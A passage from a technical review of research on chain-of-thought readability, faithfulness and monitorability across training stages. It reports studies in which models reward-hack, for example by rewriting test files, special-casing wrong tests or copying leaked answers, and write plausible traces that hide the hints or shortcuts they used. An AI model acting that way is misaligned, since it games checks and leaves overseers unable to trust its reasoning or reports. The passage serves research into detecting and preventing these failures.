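| Models trained on readable traces | Improve in ways the filter did not test | Improve only in the features the filter tested |
| Invented terms, skipped steps and other unfiltered habits | Become rarer | Persist, even after a restart |
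| Accuracy of the restarted models | No clear prediction | Close to the reinforced model's |

A mixed result is quite possible, since both readings can be true at once. The measurement after the next reinforcement stage separately tests whether any re-anchoring lasts.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Several have tested parts of it, and their results depend a good deal on how they measured readability.

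### Measuring readability

Language consistency is the easiest measure to automate, since a program can count words or characters. But it can penalize mixed-language text that makes sense, and it can give a perfect score to gibberish written entirely in English. A commenter on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in which about 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English around them.

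Human ratings measure readability most directly, but they are slow, and hard mathematics needs expert readers. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used a language model as the rater. It scores each trace from 0 to 4 for *legibility*, whether the user could follow it, and for *coverage*, whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They rated only correct responses to difficult questions, where a model probably needs its written reasoning. To test the rater, they altered traces by encoding them, filling them with nonsense words or deleting important steps, and confirmed that the appropriate score fell.

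DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. It would get that legibility score if about 3% of its traces lost one point each. A supervised round could hardly improve on that, so the crossed experiment would need a harder scale or side-by-side comparisons. The legibility scale also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a confused trace can get full marks if a person can follow it.

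A third approach is to see whether a weaker model can use the trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave small models the opening portion of a stronger model's trace and had them finish the problem. It repeated this with increasingly long portions and called the small models' average accuracy *transfer utility*. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gave readers part of a model's trace without the question and had them guess the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

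In the baker's problem, hiding the question from the reader model helps expose the cancelling errors. Without its final number, the trace ends with "6 × 12 = 62; 62 − 47 =". A competent reader model will predict 15 instead of the 25 in the full trace, which exposes the fault. If the question were visible, the reader model might compute 25 from the question instead of the trace. The mixed-language trace would pass with the question hidden or shown if the reader model can process Chinese, even though many people couldn't follow it.

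These tests favour traces that spell everything out. Roytburg and colleagues found that models with high transfer utility, including R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking, often wrote long and repetitive traces. A trace that contains the answer early on would also help the reader without explaining anything. The researchers therefore separately measured how evenly useful information is spread through a trace, and checked that early appearances of the answer did not explain their rankings.

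### Measuring distance from an earlier model

Researchers can also measure how surprising the new traces would be to an earlier checkpoint. For a trace y of T tokens sampled from the new model, the average difference is

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If d averages near 0 over many traces, the two models write in much the same way. A fall in d after a supervised round is some evidence of re-anchoring if the old model wrote clearly. However, a model restarted from the old model's checkpoint has an automatic advantage, so the reference should be a different model that also writes readable prose. A low d also doesn't guarantee readability, because a trace stuck in a loop is very predictable.

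Averaging over every token can also hide the changes that matter most, because they may occur at only a few positions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated text from Qwen3-4B-Base, but wherever a GRPO-trained copy had a different first choice of token, they used the copy's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, average accuracy was 10.0% for the base model, 19.3% for the GRPO-trained copy and 18.4% for the combination. Those few substitutions therefore account for about nine-tenths of the gain.

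One of those choices is the first word, which is nearly always "Alright" in the reinforced model's responses. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and then continue on its own, accuracy rose to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. The traces in DeepSeek's supervised data often have the same conversational tone. An apparent change of tone can therefore produce part of the accuracy gain, and a filter that removed such openings as padding might make the model worse at mathematics.

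### What pass@1 and pass@k can detect

If a restarted model has copied the reinforced one, its pass@1 should be similar. Pass@k shows whether it also copied the range of problems that the reinforced model can solve. Researchers usually draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers in 16 samples, the estimate of pass@8 is 77%.

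When k is large, lucky guesses can raise a model's pass@k score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts. Real models guess better than random, so their chance is higher. Comparing two models by pass@k is safer if someone also checks the reasoning in a sample of the rare successes.

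Guo and colleagues report that R1 has a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0% on AIME 2024. A round that only made R1 more consistent on problems it sometimes solves could therefore raise its pass@1 by at most about 10 points.

### The 32-billion-parameter comparison

The best-known evidence that imitation can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning comes from DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one copy with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science for more than 10,000 steps. It fine-tuned another on the 800,000 samples from R1's supervised round, with no reinforcement learning.

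| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Fine-tuning on R1's traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, average accuracy | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The reinforced copy's majority vote over 64 answers still scored 12.6 points below the fine-tuned copy's average single attempt. If the reinforced copy had merely been inconsistent, voting should have closed much of the gap. The traces seem to have taught the fine-tuned copy things that the other copy had not found in 10,000 steps of its own.

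Guo and colleagues conclude that distilling a powerful model into a smaller one works very well, while a small model that relies on reinforcement learning needs enormous compute and may still perform worse. They also say that surpassing human intelligence may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The comparison shares a weakness with other experiments that train small models on R1's solutions if it is used as evidence about a round of self-generated traces. The teacher is about 20 times the student's size and could supply solutions that the student might never have found, whereas a model's own traces can only make its existing solutions more common or teach them to an earlier version of the model.

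The 72.6 therefore shows that a model can learn to reason from another model's written traces, but it doesn't measure how much a model gains from imitating itself. A closer test would be to sample correct traces from the 32-billion-parameter reinforced copy, fine-tune a fresh Qwen2.5-32B on them, and see whether it reaches about 47. DeepSeek's comparison doesn't include such a model. The closest evidence from R1's own training is that Dev3 matched Dev2, a teacher of the same size.

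The comparison provides little evidence about readability, because DeepSeek had already filtered the traces for readability and measured only the answers. The fine-tuned copy probably writes more readably than the one trained with reinforcement learning, but it would have learned to do so from the same text it learned mathematics from.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds anything new

The solutions a supervised round can copy depend on what the reinforcement stage discovered. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning discovers new solutions, and Hu and colleagues survey the two main positions. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforced models outperform their base models when each gets one attempt, but that the base models catch up when both get many. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already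 produce. By contrast, *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reported solutions that were absent from the base model's samples.

Several papers from 2026 support the first position. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, as AIME does, that drop would be a single problem, so it is weak evidence that the model got worse at 64 attempts. It is better evidence that the model didn't improve there.

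*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each one at least once in 64 samples and was right on about a quarter of attempts, so these were near misses, and harder problems might give a different result. The paper also reports that 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure that ignores formatting, which its authors consider a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

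*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to factual questions. Reinforced models clearly led at up to 64 attempts, and their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. But recalling a fact takes fewer steps than solving an olympiad problem, so the model has less scope to combine steps in a new way.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues don't clearly support either side. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the base model's existing preferences, sharpening them directly should have a similar effect. The researchers tested this with a sampling method that favours traces with high overall probability under the base model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the reinforced model, and there was no consistent gain on AIME. The reinforced model had learned to make choices that the base model would rarely make.

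Yet the reinforced model had also lost variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 61.4% of the AIME problems, while the combination of the two models solved 67.5%. The combination uses more compute per attempt because it runs both models at every token, but it shows that most of the gain in accuracy is possible with a smaller loss of variety.

Part of the dispute is over what "new" means. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so very little is strictly outside its distribution. "New" should instead depend on whether a solution is likely enough to turn up in practice. This weakens an argument presented in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that reinforcement learning can't expand a model's reasoning because it never introduces tokens from outside the base model's distribution.

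Suppose a solution needs four unusual choices, and the base model makes each one 3% of the time. It will make all four less than once in a million attempts, so a test with 256 samples will almost certainly miss the solution. If reinforcement learning raises each choice to 70%, perhaps by rewarding them separately on easier problems, the model will find the solution 24% of the time. The base model could already make each choice, but for practical purposes the combination is new. Hu and colleagues reconcile the evidence in a similar way. In controlled tasks, models learned to solve new kinds of problem through reinforcement learning when fine-tuning had first taught them the separate skills, but not when it had taught them complete reasoning traces.

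If reinforcement learning only concentrates existing solutions, a supervised round can make the restarted model more consistent, but at large k the model should solve no more problems than its ancestor. Another reinforcement stage would have little left to find unless the round restored some variety. If reinforcement learning assembles new combinations, a single trace can show all four choices in order. The round could then teach the ancestor a solution it would almost never have sampled, and later stages could build on it.

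The crossed experiment could test this by choosing problems that the earlier checkpoint never solves in, say, 1,000 attempts but the reinforced model sometimes does. If a restarted model also solves similar problems outside its training set, the round taught it more than consistency. These problems would be especially useful for studying readability, because Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that traces become strange mainly when a model has to learn something new. If so, a readability filter would remove new solutions more often than familiar ones.

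### Comparing traces across models

Comparisons between finished models have produced reports of unreadable reasoning, along with an instructive mistake. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, had GPT-4o rate the illegibility of traces from several models, with higher scores being worse, and R1 did badly. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different company hosting R1. Both runs used 100 graduate-level science questions with three samples each.

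| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second version was easier to read and more accurate, which suggests that the first host was running the model badly. Of the 60 least legible traces in the original run, 42 led to wrong answers. Jose replied that he found this convincing and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. He still thinks unreadable passages may help a model, since a passage can be useful even when a clearer one would have been better. Sullivan and Koller cite his original findings to support their own account and do not mention the correction.

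A software fault in serving one checkpoint could look like a change in its reasoning, so researchers should run every model on the same software and check each model's accuracy against published scores before rating any traces. They should also compare raters, since *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes limits to what model judges can detect. The paper also describes difficulty in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

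Different measures rank the same models differently. R1 gets almost full marks in the evaluation by Emmons and colleagues. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, which covered about 84,000 traces from 12 models, a later version of R1 ranked third for transfer utility. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces ranked near the bottom, even though it was almost as accurate. This hints that a student can copy a teacher's answers better than the qualities that make the teacher's reasoning useful to others. But the student learned from the original R1, not the later version, and is much smaller, so the gap could have another cause.

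Across all 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to have slightly lower transfer utility, with a rank correlation of −0.35. With so few models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

The strangest published traces come from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* disagree about why. Some think reasoning drifts away from ordinary language whenever developers reward only answers and do nothing to prevent the drift. Others point out that many models with similar or greater ability write much more clearly than o3, and suspect that if a model's reasoning is readable before reinforcement learning, that is often enough to keep it readable during training.

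Both sides of the argument cite Anthropic's models. According to one commenter, Anthropic has said it stopped directly rewarding the form of the reasoning from Claude 4.5 onward, but still fine-tuned those models on traces from earlier ones before reinforcement learning. If that is right, imitation may have passed a readable style from one generation to the next. Another commenter takes the same account as evidence that readable traces need deliberate training. Both explanations predict readable traces here, which is why the argument has gone on so long.

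A supervised stage may even have made o3 harder to read. A commenter who worked on a study of o3 writes that the extreme repetition appeared almost entirely after safety training. Traces from before that training had drifted in meaning but looked more like private shorthand. *Deliberative alignment*, OpenAI's method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, includes fine-tuning on the reasoning itself. The comparison covers safety training as a whole, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the repetition, but it is a reason not to assume that supervised training always helps.

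One participant asks why developers don't filter old traces for legibility before training a new model on them. This is the readability filter in the crossed experiment. One possible reason is that nearly all of o3's traces contained some odd language, so there was no clean set to select.

### Following readability through training

Studies that follow one model through training avoid many of these problems. OpenAI found that the same words came to mean different things over successive checkpoints of o3's reinforcement learning. A dictionary-based test would miss this change because the words are ordinary English.

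Traces can also improve during reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that observers can often monitor a model more easily through its traces early in reinforcement learning, even though the reward doesn't target this. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the training data, and allowing longer responses may reduce it. The stronger MAI-Thinking-1 traces, which contained better reasons, also came after more outcome training. Researchers who measured readability only after a supervised round could therefore credit the round with an improvement that reinforcement learning had already made.

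*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) comes closest to testing each stage in turn. It uses public checkpoints of OLMo-3 from pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The prompts contained hints at an answer, and the test was whether the model disclosed using them. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the hints most often but also disclosed this most often. It often worked out the correct answer, wrote that the hint disagreed, and stated that it would follow the hint anyway. Preference training reduced disclosure, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. The test measures disclosure, not readability, and OLMo-3 was fine-tuned only before reinforcement learning, so the paper could not test the effect of a later round.

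Sullivan and Koller ran the published experiment closest to the crossed experiment. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning separately. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds. The two methods reached different accuracies, so Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints with similar scores. They then had three other small models predict each answer from part of the trace.

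| Model | Correct before training, in first or last answer | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Difference in legibility at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

A negative difference means the reinforced model's traces were harder to follow. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer instead of generating another question. Its traces stayed about as legible as the fine-tuned version's. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their traces became harder to follow. In one example, Llama's reasoning confuses the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog.

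Other runs of the same reinforced model, used as readers, also did worse on the Llama and Gemma traces than fine-tuned readers did on fine-tuned traces. Each run seems to have changed in a different way. In a crossed experiment with only one run per condition, one of these accidental differences could easily look like an effect of the filter.

The result is good evidence that the form of reasoning depends on the training method even when accuracy is similar. But three models are too few to establish that new tasks cause the drift, since the models differ in other ways. The reader models may also have seen GSM8K solutions during training, which would make the fine-tuned models' style easier for them to follow.

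Most importantly, the models were fine-tuned on GSM8K's own human-annotated solutions, whereas a model in a self-generated round imitates text from a reinforced model. The experiment supports using human examples as an anchor but does not show what happens when a model imitates itself.

The same gap affects Sullivan and Koller's theory. They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, and prove that it is bounded under supervised fine-tuning but unbounded under outcome reward. The bound depends on the training data. If a model trained with outcome reward wrote that data in a private shorthand, fine-tuning would keep the new model close to the shorthand, and the bound on its drift from human language could be very large.

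They also prove that restricting drift restricts the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable may therefore reduce performance. This is less worrying than it sounds because their definition of drift counts answers as well as traces. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time and a model gets it wrong once in 10,000 attempts. The divergence from the answers alone is about 0.6, even if the model explains itself in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem can hold without any change in the traces and that they have not measured how steep the trade-off is in practice. An easy way to start measuring it would be to replace the GSM8K solutions in their experiment with a reinforced model's own correct traces, filtered for readability in one version and unfiltered in the other.

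## Checking for faults that survive the filter

A trace can be correct and easy to follow without describing how the model got its answer. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID. On one problem, their model wrote a plausible derivation that ended in the hidden answer, 6, and never mentioned the ID. Without the ID, the model answered 5. A filter for correct, readable, single-language traces would have kept the first response.

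### How a readable trace can leave out the cause

When a model writes its final answer, it can draw on the prompt directly as well as on the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three conditions for a faithful trace. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
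- **Completeness:** for someone who has the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

Suppose the baker's problem also says that a colleague thinks 25 rolls are left, and the model writes the clean trace. The trace is sufficient, because anyone can get 25 from it. It is incomplete if the model would have written the same trace but answered 35 when the colleague's guess was 35. It is unnecessary if the model would have answered 25 after any trace.

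A filter that only reads text can check sufficiency. Completeness and necessity depend on what the model would have done with a different prompt or trace, so checking them requires changing the prompt or trace and running the model again. To label their data, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct ID with a wrong one and counted a response as genuine only if the model answered correctly both times.

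Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested necessity by cutting traces short. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k of the trace's T tokens. Their score is

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. If the model is already as sure of 25 before it writes "6 × 12" as it is at the end, the score is near 0. That may only mean that the question is easy, so a low score is worrying mainly on problems the model should need to work through.

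### Hint tests and the effect of reinforcement learning

Most faithfulness tests use planted hints. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, a judge checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint in a well-known test of whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Outcome reinforcement learning improved these rates modestly and then stopped helping. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

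Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged hints least often (35.5%) when told that they had given the suggested answer earlier, and most often (79.4%) when the hint was presented as a stolen answer key.

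R1 scored 74.8% in these tests, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the hosted model may have changed. The choice of judge alone can change a score that much. For hints quoting a professor's opinion, one judge found acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases, while a method that began with keyword matching found it in 97.3%. A single score is therefore weak evidence about a model, but researchers can compare two checkpoints if they keep the hints and the judge the same.

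Newer experiments give more reason to doubt that outcome reward makes traces faithful. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more often as training continued but rarely mentioned the hints. A correctness filter would make this harder to notice, because a model that always copied the hint would still be right on 75% of problems, and all of those traces would pass. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, also found that faithfulness generally fell during reinforcement learning.

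Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks. Its CIR score fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency score fell on 17. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer without a reasoning trace worked about as well, so the model probably hadn't needed one.

They also found that a little supervised training on high-quality traces before reinforcement learning raised both measures, and that both kept rising afterwards. This is some of the best evidence that a supervised stage can make a model rely on its written reasoning. But the traces were expert examples rather than a reinforced model's own output, and the supervised training came before reinforcement learning rather than between two stages of it.

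### Traits that pass through filtered data

Wang and colleagues came close to testing a supervised round directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on prompts that leaked the answer, and stopped before the model was mostly cheating. They then sampled responses, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the reinforcement-learned checkpoint on them. The table shows accuracy on responses that stayed correct when the leaked hint was swapped for a wrong one.

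| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then fine-tuning on correct traces | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then fine-tuning on correct traces that also passed a gradient test | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning continued instead | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% |

On code, a round that filtered only for correctness made the model worse at the real task and better at exploiting the leak. The gradient test calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make each trace more likely, then sorts the traces into two groups by those changes. A strong language model inspects 16 traces from each group to identify the cheating group. On code, the test's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was about 80%, compared with about 10% for a language model that only read the traces.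 The experiment did not include a restart from an earlier checkpoint or another reinforcement learning stage after the round.

A later reinforcement learning stage can greatly increase cheating that starts from a few bad traces. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the cheating experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. They fine-tuned on traces from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated, and then applied reinforcement learning. One 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, almost always by rewriting the test file, a method found in o4-mini's traces. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target number in the problem instead. This suggests that the traces taught a particular way to cheat, although the two models also differed in size.

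#### Clean answers, suspicious reasoning

In those experiments, some of the training examples were cheats. The 2025 forum post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment that removed every cheat the researchers could find. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test case was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one. The model wrote a special case 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a language-model judge and by hand, which left 146 examples.

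They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than before training. When they kept the instruction during training, it cheated less. Half of the honest traces mentioned test cases and 32% included a stated intention to pass them, so the model most likely learned to think about the tests and sometimes acted on those thoughts. They did not train a model on the answers alone, which would have tested this explanation.

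The starting model also mattered, since the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. If this applies to supervised rounds, training on honest traces from a model that often thinks about its checker could increase cheating in a clean earlier checkpoint while reducing it in the one trained with reinforcement learning. This would weaken the argument that restarting from the earlier checkpoint leaves bad habits behind. The closest match to this experiment in practice is a round that changes the prompt between sampling and training. Microsoft AI did this when it moved its model to a chat format, though its prompts did not encourage cheating.

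#### Subliminal learning

A trait can pass from one model to another even through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write number sequences, code or reasoning traces. They removed any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest, and the student acquired the trait. They found no transfer between independently initialized models. According to their theory, when the teacher and student share a starting point, training on the teacher's output will, under certain conditions, move the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the output is about.

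*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the most extreme case, training on number sequences from a teacher told to love Donald Trump raised the share of replies naming him as a favourite politician from 0.06% to about 78%. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Even Qwen named some animals as its favourite less often after training on numbers from a teacher told to love them. A simple classifier could hardly tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so a person inspecting the data would have found little sign of the bias.

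Findings from later work conflict on when transfer happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. Transfer also depended on context. A Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of replies when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty, close to the original 8.9%.

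Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when every weight was trained, but in a much smaller model of 160 million parameters. They also found that the teacher and student need not share a base model, though sharing one helps a great deal. In the table, a run counts as showing transfer if the student named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did.

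| What teacher and student shared | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights but not the order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of data but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

On-policy distillation also passed on preferences, and it took fewer training steps. This matters for the recent models whose developers use it to merge specialists.

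Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same base, as they do when a supervised round restarts from an ancestor of the reinforced model. Some of the reinforced model's habits could therefore plausibly pass to its successor through traces that look clean. But in these experiments, researchers deliberately gave each teacher a single preference. None of the experiments tested habits acquired during a long reinforcement stage, or followed such habits through a full alternating run.

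### Gaining accuracy from meaningless traces

If models learned from traces by following the logic, training on bad traces should make them less accurate. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch on half a million mazes, each with its shortest path and a record of the search that found it. A program could check every step of a model's search. For some models, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the search from a different maze.

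| Training data | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0% |

The shuffled traces were useless as explanations, but they raised accuracy as much as the correct ones did. Mixing a small share of shuffled traces into the correct ones lowered accuracy, so the models seem to have benefited from the traces being consistent rather than correct.

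Valmeekam and colleagues then applied GRPO. A model trained on correct traces for another type of maze went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. If a developer had then sampled that model and kept every correct solution, more than half of the training set would have had invalid traces. With the first type of maze, validity stayed near 98%, so GRPO does not always cause this decline.

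The next reinforcement stage can also hide the effects of a bad supervised stage. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic mistakes into solutions to grade-school problems and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on them. They scored each model by the chance that at least one of two answers was right.

| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
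|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted | 13.8% | About 60% |
| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | – | 69.3% |

One of the three-line examples gives the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. Eight similar examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, so results from such tiny sets probably vary a lot. But nearly all of the larger sets of three-line examples, right or wrong, also beat the full solutions. Across all the models, accuracy after fine-tuning was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after GRPO. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a response and that the model finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

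A developer therefore can't infer from a good final score that the traces in the supervised round were sound, or that the finished model's own traces are. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a model trained only on valid traces. As problems grew from 15 operations to 23, the share of its correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% to 31.6%. Training on valid traces did substantially improve accuracy on unfamiliar problems in that experiment, but in the maze experiment shuffled traces usually did better on unfamiliar mazes. Sound traces may help accuracy on some tasks, but accuracy is a poor test of whether traces are sound. All of these experiments used small models and narrow tasks, and harder problems may leave less room for meaningless steps.

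### Whether to select traces for appearance

Developers disagree about whether to filter traces for readability. Readable traces are easier for people to check, and experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that good examples can lead a model to rely more on the reasoning it writes.

One objection is that readers may prefer traces that are less useful for training. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating traces as a model's thoughts, reports a question-answering experiment in which R1's long, meandering traces produced a more accurate student model than the traces people found easiest to understand. People rated R1's traces lowest for interpretability.

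A more serious objection is that selecting traces for their appearance makes them weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 correct traces depend on a shortcut, and 60 of those mention it. Removing every trace that mentions the shortcut leaves 940, of which 40 still use it. The share that use it falls from 10% to about 4%, which is an improvement, but none of the remaining 40 mentions it. A model that imitates them learns to use the shortcut without mentioning it, and someone reading its traces may conclude that it no longer uses the shortcut.

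The perfect-labels experiment makes the choice harder, because there the suspicious reasoning apparently caused the damage. One commenter on the post notes that the result seems to favour penalizing suspicious intentions in the trace, but calls this "the forbidden technique". The worry is that a model under such pressure may learn to hide its intentions instead of dropping them. A filter applied once exerts less of this pressure than a reward applied at every update, but repeated rounds of filtering add to it.

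Rewarding good reasoning directly is also risky. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports that training could collapse onto shortcuts when the model got credit only if its answer was right and its reasoning trace supported that answer.

Selecting traces by how the model behaves seems safer than selecting them by what they say. A developer can change the hint in a prompt, rerun it, and drop the trace if the answer changes too, which doesn't select directly for wording. Jia and colleagues instead changed the weight update during reinforcement learning to discourage the model from taking its answer straight from the prompt. The reward still depended only on the answer, and the models' traces showed their use of shortcuts more openly. Rules about language or paragraph length, like DeepSeek's, are probably less harmful than rules about what a trace may say,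 because they rarely remove the evidence a reviewer needs.

### Checks a reviewer can run

**Hint tests before and after the round.** The reviewer should test both models with the same questions, hints and judge. Besides the acknowledgment rate, the reviewer should count how many of all the questions have an answer that a hint changed without the model acknowledging it. Suppose that out of 100 questions, hints change 40 of the old model's answers, and it acknowledges the hint in 30 of those cases. After the round, hints change only 15 answers, and the model acknowledges the hint in 5. The acknowledgment rate has fallen from 75% to 33%, but each model left a hint's influence unacknowledged 10 times, and the new one is much harder to mislead.

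Small tests are also noisy. If hints change about 150 answers for each model and the acknowledgment rate is near 60%, a difference of less than about 11 points could easily be chance. Adding a neutral sentence instead of a hint shows how often answers change even without a hint.

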